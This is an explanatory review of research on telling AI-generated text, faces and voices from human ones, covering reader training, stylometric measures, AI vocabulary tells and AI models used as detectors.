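How often people used language models made no detectable difference in either group, which agrees with the live conversation tests. So these people learned something from about half an hour of corrected examples that they apparently had not learned from months of ordinary use.

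### How fast the readers improved

The statistical model measures learning in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

so someone who guesses has log odds of 0. In the group with feedback, each further pair raised the log odds by an estimated 0.053. Suppose that these readers started at about 55%, the level at which readers without feedback remained. This corresponds to log odds of 0.20. There are 16 steps from the first pair to the seventeenth, which gives

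0.20 + 16 × 0.053 ≈ 1.05

and converting back gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.05)) ≈ 0.74

| Pair | Approximate accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|
| 1st | 55% |
| 5th | 60% |
| 9th | 65% |
| 13th | 70% |
| 17th | 74% |

The average of this curve over all 17 pairs is 65%, which matches the group's actual score. The 74% endpoint is an approximation from the model's estimate, not a measurement. The confidence interval for the rise per pair is 0.027 to 0.079, and a curve with the same average would end at about 70% with the lower value and 78% with the higher one. Accuracy on individual pairs varied too much to confirm the curve's shape, although the group with feedback was consistently ahead in the second half of the session.

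Accuracy can't keep rising at this rate for long. Readers would reach 94% by the fiftieth pair, and nobody knows whether 100-word passages differ enough for any reader to do that well.

Even so, the calculation gives an idea of how quickly a model can stop passing. At the start, readers mistook GPT-4o's text for the human one in about 45% of pairs, which many people would call a pass. By the end of the session, the figure was perhaps 26%. GPT-4o's texts came from the same pool throughout, so the drop came from a change in the readers.

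### Earlier attempts

Earlier evidence on training was discouraging. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), untrained people couldn't tell GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones. The study tested three kinds of short training: instructions about which signs were useful and which were misleading, labelled examples with explanations, and pairs of human and AI texts with explanations. Only the labelled examples produced a significant improvement, and even after training, accuracy was only about 55%, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports.

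This result is closer to the Czech one than it looks, since 65% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts. The remaining difference may come from the kind of training, because the Czech readers got 17 chances to discover that their assumptions were wrong, whereas Clark and colleagues gave people a short lesson before they began. A short lesson was enough for beginners in chick sexing, but they learned about a single feature that decides most cases. Perhaps GPT-3's writing had no feature that reliable, or nobody had found one yet.

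*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) describes an online detection game made by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Players read a passage one sentence at a time. It begins as human writing and switches to a language model's output at some point, and players have to say where. According to Penn Engineering's *In Question*, they also explain how they recognized the model's text, and they receive a score.

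The players did significantly better than chance. This alone doesn't show that they learned, because they could have been good at the game from the start, but Chris Callison-Burch, who led the research, says they improved. He says people begin with wrong ideas about the errors a machine will make and correct them over time if they get enough examples and explicit instruction. Useful signs of machine text included lapses in common sense, faulty logic and irrelevant remarks.

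Liam Dugan, one of the game's designers, warned that these signs would not last. Five years earlier, models could not stay on topic or write a fluent sentence, but by the time of the study they rarely made grammatical mistakes. He expected their errors to keep changing, so people would have to keep training. A player who mastered the game in 2022 learned to catch errors that the models of 2026 make much less often.

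### Improvement within a session

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether people get better just by judging one text after another. Loth and colleagues reported an early rise in accuracy, but this may have reflected only growing suspicion. Accuracy fell after about 30 news texts, which they attribute to tiredness, but the fall is based on a minority of participants, since at least three quarters rated 22 texts or fewer. They also report only 2,318 ratings, although they say each of the 1,054 participants rated at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270.

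An earlier analysis of data from the same website has a more serious problem. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a learning effect in 918 ratings by 154 people, based on a fall in the average rating early in the session. The scale ran from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine), so the fall means that people were calling more texts human. If most of the texts were AI-written, as in the later study, the participants were getting worse at telling them apart from human writing.

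Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, found that judges' choices barely changed during a session. The 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of short opinion pieces and picked the one "written by a human". Both writers in each pair had access to the same chatbot, but only one had seen a warning that AI-detection software would check the result. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece 45.9% of the time early in a session, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% late. Most of the writers had pasted in large parts of the chatbot's answers, so there was usually no purely human text to recognise. Judges also saw only eight pairs on average, which gave them little opportunity to learn.

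Practice without correction seems to teach people very little in one sitting. The Czech readers who got no feedback didn't improve over 17 pairs, and the 214 people tested by Kalashnikova and colleagues hardly improved over about 37 texts.

### Training with faces

Researchers have done more training experiments with AI-generated faces than with text. Most used faces from StyleGAN, a family of image generators whose portraits look so typical that people often judge them to be real more readily than they do actual photographs. Untrained people can therefore score below 50% when asked to tell the two apart.

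In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 283 super-recognisers, who do exceptionally well on face recognition tests, and 381 other people. Some first had about five minutes of training, in which they saw six AI faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline, and then judged ten faces with feedback. One version of the test showed single faces and the other showed pairs. The table leaves out a second comparison group that had no training.

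| Group | AI faces caught without training | AI faces caught with training | Pairs correct without training | Pairs correct with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary participants | 31% | 51% | 42% | 48% |

The share of AI faces that people detected overstates the effect of the training, because trained people also became more likely to call any face fake. The results on pairs of faces avoid this problem and show a gain of 10 percentage points for super-recognisers and 6 for the others, who still did no better than chance. For ordinary people, five minutes of training removed a misleading assumption about what real faces look like but didn't give them a usable skill.

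Gray and colleagues recruited separate groups for each condition instead of assigning people at random. Differences in talent probably don't explain the apparent effect of training, because the trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower on some face-recognition tests than the untrained ones. But super-recognisers beat the others both with and without training, so talent and practice may well both have contributed to the experienced readers' success with articles.

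An experiment that did assign people at random found a much smaller effect. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), 184 people took an online test, and those given a short training session scored only 2.79 percentage points higher than the untrained group. They had become better at recognising AI faces but worse at recognising real ones. Much of the change was therefore probably greater suspicion of all faces.

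Two programmes published in 2026 direct people's attention to the overall impression a face makes instead of to faults in the image. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) had 45 people attend to six qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and memorability, without telling them how to use these to judge the faces. Everyone improved on faces they hadn't trained with, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A separate group took the test twice without training, and their results showed that practice didn't explain the gain. A team in Canada repeated the main result online. Accuracy can only nearly double if it starts at around 50% or lower, so part of the improvement may again come from dropping a false assumption. But the best participants became almost perfect, far beyond what the five-minute training achieved.

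The other programme, DISCERN-AI, takes 15 to 20 minutes and tells people which signs to look for. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), people learn that well-proportioned and familiar-looking faces are more likely to be AI-generated, that memorable ones are more likely to be real, and that they should ignore smooth skin and smiles. Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024) tested the programme in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, which covers four experiments with 661 people. Participants' accuracy rose from below chance to above it. They caught more AI faces and mistook fewer real faces for AI, so the training didn't just make them more suspicious.

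The Southampton team gave some participants a surprise test 20 days later, and the training was still effective. Computer models that used the same signs were right 94% of the time, more often than the people were. The signs therefore contained most of the information needed to detect AI output, but people who had just learned them couldn't yet make full use of it.

### Training with cloned voices

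Training gave a weaker result for voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played Mandarin sentences to 30 native speakers, who judged whether each voice was human or AI. One third of the recordings were human, one third were AI clones, and one third were better clones, made by a program that had first trained on a longer recording of the speaker. The listeners judged 297 sentences, heard about 12 minutes of training audio made up of nine stories labelled as human or AI, and then judged 297 more sentences.

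Yang and colleagues measured sensitivity, which separates the ability to hear a difference from any leaning towards one answer. It rose from 0.38 to 0.54, equivalent to an unbiased listener going from about 58% to 61% correct on an even mix of voices. For the better clones alone, the equivalent rise was from about 55% to 57%. The overall rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), while the listeners' leaning changed much more clearly. They suggest that people may have learned from the labels that most of the recordings were AI and adjusted their answers.

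The listeners also wore electrodes on their scalps. Their brain responses to the three kinds of recording differed reliably after the training, but not before. Yang and colleagues conclude that the brain had begun to register differences that the listeners couldn't yet use. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the researchers tested each session separately, and a significant result in only one of them doesn't prove that anything changed between them. The study also had no untrained group, so any change could have come from hearing the first 297 sentences rather than from the labelled stories.

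Unlike participants in the Czech experiment, listeners to the labelled stories were told which voice was which without having to guess first, so they never found out that a particular judgment was wrong. That may be why they improved so little, though the training lasted only 12 minutes and good clones may be hard to tell from real voices.

### Months later, with a newer model

The longest follow-up in any of these experiments was the surprise test after 20 days, which used faces. The Czech readers did everything in one session, so nobody knows whether they could still recognise GPT-4o's writing months later. General research on perceptual learning gives only loose guidance. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth and colleagues point out that resistance to misinformation may fade without refreshers, and the same could be true of the ability to recognise AI output. If so, an old system that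 people had learned to recognise might pass again once they stopped seeing its output.

Even less evidence covers models released after the training. The Czech readers saw new passages at every step, so their skill carried over to new texts, but all the texts came from a single version of GPT-4o. Their skill could fail on a newer model, as the experienced reader's rules failed when o1-pro appeared.

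Gray and colleagues describe experiments with morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Training helped people spot the morphs when the pictures had obvious flaws such as blurred hair. When other researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as unusually smooth skin, the training had no effect. Gray and colleagues expect training on visible flaws to become less useful as image generators improve.

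Dawel and colleagues hope overall impressions will last longer, because they think generative AI has a built-in tendency to produce certain kinds of faces. This is plausible but untested. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says the team still has to find out whether the training works for other generators and how to make its benefits last. Their training, the most successful of 2026, used faces from StyleGAN3, a generator that dates from 2021.

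One experiment could address both gaps for text. Researchers would train a randomly chosen half of their participants to detect one model's writing, then test everyone six months later on unseen texts from that model and from another released since the training. The untrained half would be even more necessary than in a one-day study, because everyone would have read another six months of AI writing by then.

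## Stylometry: measurable differences and how they change over time

Whether a reader's skill carries over to the next model depends on which features the two models share. Researchers can look for these features without readers, by counting them. Stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, is much older than chatbots, and scholars have often used it to work out who wrote disputed texts. The cognitive scientist Roger Kreuz gives two examples in Interaksyon's *Too many em dashes?* (2025). Scholars used it to identify Ruth Plumly Thompson as the author of a disputed *Wizard of Oz* book, and to show that the widow of the Confederate general George Pickett had made up the love letters he supposedly sent her.

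### Burrows's Delta

Both cases used Burrows's Delta, a technique that the Australian scholar John Burrows invented. It compares how often texts use very common words such as "the" and "and". These words occur in almost every text, whatever its subject, and few writers pay attention to how often they use them.

The first step is to count each word's uses per 1,000 words. Some words naturally vary more than others from text to text, so the next step is to standardise the counts, using the word's average and standard deviation in a large reference collection:

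z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

The Delta between texts A and B is the average difference between their z values, ignoring the sign, over all n words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

A small Delta means the texts have similar styles. The table shows invented rates for three words, per 1,000 words of text, with z values in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Human sample | AI sample | Unknown text |
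|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 58 (−0.25) | 64 (0.50) | 62 (0.25) |
| and | 28 | 5 | 26 (−0.40) | 36 (1.60) | 34 (1.20) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 6 (0.50) | 2 (−1.50) | 3 (−1.00) |

For the unknown text, this gives

Δ(unknown, human) = (0.50 + 1.60 + 1.50) / 3 = 1.20

Δ(unknown, AI) = (0.25 + 0.40 + 0.50) / 3 ≈ 0.38

so its style is much closer to the AI sample's. The unknown text differs from the human sample by four uses of "the" and only three of "but", yet "but" contributes three times as much to the result, because its rate usually varies so little.

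Real analyses use many more words and need fairly long texts. Kreuz mentions a 2016 study that found the method may need at least 1,000 words from each author. Someone who uses "but" five times per 1,000 words on average will leave it out of about 60% of their 100-word passages by chance, so such habits are hard to measure in a short student essay.

### Grammar, vocabulary and tone

Later studies also count grammatical features and use a trained classifier to weight each one. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured 66 features in texts ranging from academic articles to television scripts. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each human text, asked them to write the next 500 in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. All six models gave usable answers for 8,290 texts.

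GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors did, as in its sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows," which contains two. It also used about twice as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages.

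A classifier using only the 66 features correctly identified which of the seven sources had written a passage 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused a large model with a smaller one from the same family. It misclassified 4.2% of the AI passages as human and 9.8% of the human passages as AI, so the total variation distance between the human passages and the mixed AI passages is at least about 0.86. When distinguishing human passages from those of a single model, the classifier was usually 93–98% accurate.

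The results also suggest that better models do not necessarily write more like people. Reinhart and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 trained only to continue text with versions trained further to follow instructions. The further training made the style less human, and the larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

Classifiers have some of the same trouble as readers with unfamiliar material. Accuracy dropped considerably when Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on scientific abstracts written by the older GPT-3.5. The classifiers trained on text from the Llama versions without instruction training did no better than guessing.

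Vocabulary also distinguishes AI essays from human ones, as Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) found in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* They asked 240 people to write about whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge. Half the participants were native English speakers, and the group's education ranged from high school to a doctorate. Four versions of ChatGPT each answered the same question 30 times. The table shows the average number of different words in a 50-word stretch of the essays, and a measure of how often they repeated a word within 20 words.

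| Writer | Different words per 50 | Nearby repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups of people | 38.3–38.7 | 16.1–16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 | 4.8 |

A classifier using four measures of vocabulary that don't depend on essay length correctly labelled 70 of 72 essays as human or AI. It could not distinguish native from non-native speakers, or doctorate holders from high school graduates. The essays by the two newest models differed most from human writing. One of these models was GPT-4.5, which had easily passed as human in live chats when given a persona prompt. Those chats may not have contained the same differences, because ChatGPT was not asked to pass for a person when it wrote the essays. Kendro and colleagues used only one essay question, and they suggest that participants paid a flat fee may have rushed their writing.

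*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it finds that people use a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases than AI models. But both results can be true, because a model may avoid repeating a word within an essay and still use the same words and phrases in essay after essay. In the larger collections that the 2026 paper compares, "one of the most" appears 2,787 times in the AI texts and 870 times in the human texts. If this explanation is right, a single AI essay can look unusually rich in vocabulary, and only someone who reads many of them will notice how similar they are.

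Human texts also differ from each other in style, so a stylistic difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI wrote a text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore measures how much two consecutive passages by the same person usually differ, and uses that amount as the unit for measuring the gap between human and AI text.

### One-sentence replies

All these passages were a few hundred words long, but Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) studied one-sentence replies in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each time in the style of a particular user, and trained a classifier to separate these replies from human ones. When the prompt described the user's personality, which is the usual method, the classifier was always at least 85% accurate.

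Pagan and colleagues next adjusted the models and their prompts to make the replies more human-like, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 70–80%. That accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4, which is still a large difference for a single sentence. The replies also moved further in meaning from what the real users had said.

After the adjustments, the classifier identified the models' replies by different features. On X, it had relied heavily on the number of hashtags and emojis, which the models at first got wrong. Once they improved, average word length and hostile language became more important. The models still had trouble with emotional tone on all three sites. Most of the models were small, and the classifier was trained on labelled replies from the same model in the same set-up, an advantage few human judges have. The figures therefore show how much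 a well-prepared judge could learn from one sentence, and ordinary users would probably do worse.

### What readers miss

A text can therefore pass with readers and still contain differences that a better judge could use. For example, inexperienced readers could barely distinguish GPT-4o's articles from human ones, but a classifier that only counted grammatical features could usually recognise its writing. The texts came from different studies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

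*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a machine might pass. Its answers might contain almost no information about their source, or the judge might fail to extract the information they contain. To tell these apart, the researchers used both AI models and more than 3,800 people as interrogators. People found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4, but GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at extracting the information as an interrogator. So at least part of people's difficulty came from failing to use information that was available. Text from the newest systems still contained such information in November 2026, when *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading AI models made very few mistakes in telling AI prose from human prose.

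Anyone can look out for a particular word once they have heard about it, whereas readers rarely count participial clauses. The history of a few such words shows what happens once people know to look for them.

### How "delve" became notorious

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2024) adapted a method used to count deaths in the Covid pandemic. It estimated how often each word in biomedical abstracts would have appeared in 2024 without ChatGPT by extending the trend from 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected and "underscores" in about 11 times as many.

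Abstracts also changed during the pandemic, but the words that became common then mostly related to the pandemic itself, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Nearly all the unusually common words of 2024 were style words, two thirds of them verbs, which no new disease or discovery would explain. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), covers more than 15 million abstracts and concludes that AI had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024.

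This is a minimum, because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, therefore tried to estimate the actual share. They expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain "these", and found it in 50%. Suppose that a share β of the abstracts went through an AI. Even if every one of those contained the word, β would have to be at least

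(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

Analyzing many words together gave much higher figures, 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. A paper counts toward these figures if an AI edited any part of it.

In March and April 2024, several research papers pointed out words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted such words month by month in abstracts on arXiv, a website where scientists post their research. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" had been rising since ChatGPT's release but began to fall almost as soon as the papers appeared. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, continued to rise, while "is" and "are", which it uses less than people do, continued to fall.

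Other researchers had suggested that "delve" declined because GPT-4o might use the word less than earlier models. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began in April, before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. They think authors kept using AI but removed the words that had become embarrassing. The different trend for "significant" fits this explanation, since the word is ordinary in scientific abstracts and the paper that had pointed it out was much less widely cited. We can't tell from the counts who deleted a word or why, but their explanation accounts for both trends better than a change of model does.

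*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) finds something similar in full papers. "Underscore" was the most prominent AI-associated word in them, perhaps because it sounds academic enough for authors to keep, whereas they may be more likely to replace "delve" and "showcase".

Embarrassment about sounding like AI affected only a small part of the vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues used a list of 379 words that had become unusually common by 2024, and almost all of them were still more common in 2025 than before ChatGPT. "Delve" would have stopped being a useful sign to readers within months, but this would hardly have affected a program that counted every word on the list.

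### The em dash

The em dash became even more notorious than "delve". Kreuz describes a study in which many people named it as a sign of AI, although they were only slightly better than chance at recognising AI text. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would stop using em dashes if a user's custom instructions told it to. This made the best-known tell easier to remove, but ChatGPT would still use em dashes by default.

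Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) counted em dashes and other signs of AI writing in almost half a million English-language web pages. The table gives their rates per 10,000 words in some of the samples.

| Sample | Em dashes | AI vocabulary | "It's not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| July 2023 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
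| January 2024 | 5.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| January 2025 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| July 2025 | 8.6 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

Pew emphasises that AI vocabulary has more than doubled since January 2023, but most of that increase came in the first six months, when the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose only from 1.6% to 2.8%. If the pages were of similar length, the additional AI pages would have needed an AI vocabulary word about every 12 words to cause the early increase. The January 2023 sample was probably unusual in some other way.

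Between January 2024 and January 2026, the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, while the frequency of AI vocabulary hardly changed, so AI-written pages probably contain fewer of these words than they used to. Em dash use doubled in the same period. The last sample dates from only two months after Altman's announcement and includes many old pages, so it can't show whether the new option made a difference.

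### A newer tell

The best 2026 evidence on whether new tells appear is a count of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that the phrase had become about seven times as common, rising from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026.

To find out whether AI models were responsible, researchers gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked them to write the papers. The table shows how many times per 1,000 words "rather than" appears, and the same rate for a related pattern in which a writer states something and then adds what it is not.

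| Writer | "Rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

The two newer models used "rather than" in all 200 papers, whereas only 60 of the original papers contained it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did not have this habit. Readers could not have learned to look for it by studying GPT-4o's writing, and those who had learned to look only for "tapestry" would now miss an obvious sign of AI writing.

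Three recent models from Anthropic also used the phrase in nearly every paper, though less often than OpenAI's newest models. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a large industry study, the website *AI tells*, in which GPT-6 Astra used constructions of this general kind about 12 times as often as human authors. A reader who notices the habit in one company's models can therefore use it to help identify text from another's.

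The phrase may come from preference training, in which human and AI raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In the public collections of such choices, answers with this kind of contrast won more often. The contrast may look careful in a single answer, and a rater who sees only that answer can't tell how tiresome it becomes when every page contains it. However, an open model whose training stages are public did not use the phrase more after preference training, so this explanation is still a conjecture for commercial models.

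If this explanation is right, removing one phrase would leave the cause in place. Some evidence supports this. Several of the newest models added more "X, not Y" patterns when they revised their papers, including some that did not use "rather than" any more often than before. But the new contrasts seldom appeared in sentences that had lost a "rather than", so the models weren't simply swapping one phrase for the other.

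### Changes in human writing

People's use of such features has also been changing. When Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated their test with 200 papers from 2026, the originals already contained 1.06 uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words, compared with 2.24 in GPT-6 Sol's versions.

Suppose that a judge sees 1,000 words and counts only this phrase. If a writer uses it at random, with an average of r uses per 1,000 words, the probability of finding none is e^(−r). Against the 2019 papers, the best rule is to call a text AI if the phrase occurs at all. This rule catches 86% of GPT-6 Sol's texts and wrongly flags 10% of the 2019 texts, so its accuracy is 88% on an even mix of the two. Against the 2026 papers, the best rule requires at least two uses, which catches 66% and wrongly flags 29%. Accuracy falls to about 68%, although GPT-6 Sol uses the phrase slightly more often than before. The three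 Anthropic models used it more than the 2019 authors did but no more than the 2026 authors, so the phrase would be little help in telling their texts from the newer papers.

Many of the 2026 authors had probably used AI, so the second comparison is partly of AI text with other AI text. Most studies of written language have this problem. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), all sixteen verbs that AI models favour had become more common in student reports, and "enhance" had increased almost ninefold. Students may have picked up some of these words from reading, but phrases such as "underscored by an F-test" suggest that many reports came partly from a chatbot.

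Even light editing by an AI can leave strong traces. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked for minimal edits to essays removed 31–56% of the pronouns and increased the number of adjectives by 40–87%. An essay that its author considers their own may therefore have much of an AI's style. Holzwarth and colleagues found that papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used to contain far fewer of the AI-associated words than papers from other countries, but had nearly caught up by 2025. AI use was also much more common in those countries, so AI editing probably explains most of the change.

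Speech is better evidence than writing of what people have adopted for themselves. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours became roughly 25–50% more common each year in academic talks and unscripted conversations (summarised in Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, 2026). A speaker may read from an AI-written script, but this is much less likely in an unscripted conversation. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that people may copy AI style, consciously or not, but expect this to affect scientific papers less and more slowly than direct editing with AI.

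People are also reading more AI text. Pew's detector found significant signs of AI on 10% of all web pages in July 2026 and on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Some of the pages flagged in 2026 are probably false alarms, because the detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that about half of new articles, blog posts and lists were written mainly by AI. That share has been level for more than a year, so people's exposure to AI text may grow more slowly than it did before.

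Some writers do the opposite and avoid whatever sounds like AI. Mezeklieva tested how long people could keep this up. In her experiment, each person edited a news article to make it look more clearly human and passed it to the next, while a simulated AI adopted earlier participants' editing strategies. Every chain kept finding changes that participants thought would help until the planned end. The vocabulary became steadily less varied, and human essays already have a less varied vocabulary than ChatGPT's. However, the participants themselves judged whether their changes worked, so the experiment doesn't show that other readers would have found the articles more human.

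### Whether indistinguishability returns

The old signs of AI writing could disappear until no useful ones are left, or new ones could replace them. Some evidence supports the first outcome. Use of "delve" fell within weeks, human and AI vocabulary have moved closer together, and people found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4. But the 2026 data mostly support the second. The newest models have strong stylistic patterns that GPT-4o lacked, and a well-prepared judge can still recognise their text.

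Imitating a particular person does not remove these habits either. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of individual human reviewers. In a plot of the reviews by style, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster, even though the models had imitated many different people. Such plots can exaggerate the separation between clusters, but this one suggests that the models kept their own styles.

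For human readers, the two outcomes may alternate, because each new model's habits take time to become known. ChatGPT had been available for more than a year before researchers identified the words it overuses, and until then most people could not use those words to recognise its writing. Readers now have to work out which words newer models overuse, and some of their guesses will be wrong. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* names "genuinely" as a current suspect but notes that nobody has studied it rigorously.

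The features that distinguish a model's existing texts from human writing remain unless human writing changes enough to hide them. GPT-4o, for example, uses "tapestry" more than 100 times as often as people do, and so far people seem to have adopted such words far too slowly to hide a difference that large.

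## AI models as judges of old and new text

Human judges are hard to test on the same texts year after year, because they remember some texts and their experience changes in ways nobody records. Old AI models stay the same as long as someone keeps them running, so a researcher can give the same documents to a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 and compare their verdicts. Desai and colleagues did this with 72 models from 13 laboratories, dating from July 2024 to November 2026.

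### The same 860 documents

Each model received one document at a time and the same prompt, with no web access and no sample texts for comparison. It judged separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas, meaning the claims, the events and their order. It listed its evidence with quotations and estimated AI's share of the prose and of the ideas, each from 0 to 1. A share of at least 0.5 counted as a verdict of AI.

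The 860 documents came from public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. People wrote 229 without AI, and AI models wrote 287. For another 294, a model wrote or edited the prose but the ideas were a person's. For the last 50, people retold a model's ideas in their own words.

GPT-4o, from August 2024, correctly identified the source of the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. These figures weight the four kinds of document equally, so guessing would score 50%.

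Every model judged the same AI texts against the same human texts, so the total variation distance between the two sets was the same each time. GPT-4o could barely tell them apart, while Fable 5.2 seldom confused them. This is direct evidence that indistinguishability decays, since only the judge changed.

The newer models might have done well because they had seen these documents, with the right answers, during training. To check this, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol 200 stories written by people or AI models after both judges' training data ended. Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 98.7% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 96.5%, less than two percentage points below their scores on the older fiction, so memory of the test documents can't explain much of the improvement.

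Two other causes are plausible. More capable models are better judges, with a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy and a general index of ability. Newer models have also been trained on more AI writing, which by one estimate made up 31% of the better-quality web text of August 2026. The newest models have both advantages, so the results can't show how much each contributes.

GPT-4o had a further handicap because most of the collections come from papers published in 2026, so it probably had to judge some text by models that didn't exist when its developers trained it. For Fable 5.2, most of the text in the collections was old. One would expect decay to happen this way, but the 94% therefore doesn't predict how well Fable 5.2 will recognise text by models released after it.

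Accuracy at judging whether the ideas came from a person or an AI also rose, from 54% for GPT-4o to 97% for Fable 5.2. In one test story, a lantern and a firefly learn a lesson about usefulness. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to an AI, because of the stock plot and stated moral, and the prose to a person, because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". Rewriting an AI's story in one's own words may therefore no longer hide where the story came from, although the test used only 50 documents.

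### Comparison with trained detectors

Most automatic detection has relied on detectors trained on large numbers of texts labelled as human or AI. Desai and colleagues compared version 4.1 of Pangram, a well-known commercial detector, with ten AI models on a larger set of 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts in English (0.01%), and Pangram flagged none.

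One error is too few to rank the two, and the true error rate could be as high as about 0.06%. The researchers had also set aside 2,002 other human documents, mainly because many weren't in English and might have passed through machine translation. With those included, Carbon flagged about 0.3% of the human texts. Even so, these rates imply a total variation distance of about 0.97 between the human and fully AI texts.

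In 2025, AI models without special training were much weaker judges. Russell and colleagues gave their 300 articles to GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 as well as to human readers. The table shows the share of AI articles that each judge detected, including the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero. Each figure is based on 30 AI articles.

| Judge | Articles by GPT-4o | By Claude 3.5 Sonnet | By o1-pro | By o1-pro, told to avoid known tells |
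|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 57% | 7% |
| o1 | 93% | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 77% | 47% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

GPT-4o was very good at identifying articles by models of its own generation, but it also flagged 10% of the human articles in those two batches as AI-generated. It was less accurate on articles by the newer o1-pro, which the experienced readers, as a group, could still identify.

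GPT-4o lacked some knowledge that the experienced readers could put into words. When the researchers gave it a guide based on those readers' explanations, it detected 80% of the ordinary o1-pro articles instead of 57%. But the guide didn't help with the articles in the last column, and it reduced o1's detection rate for ordinary o1-pro articles from 40% to 13%.

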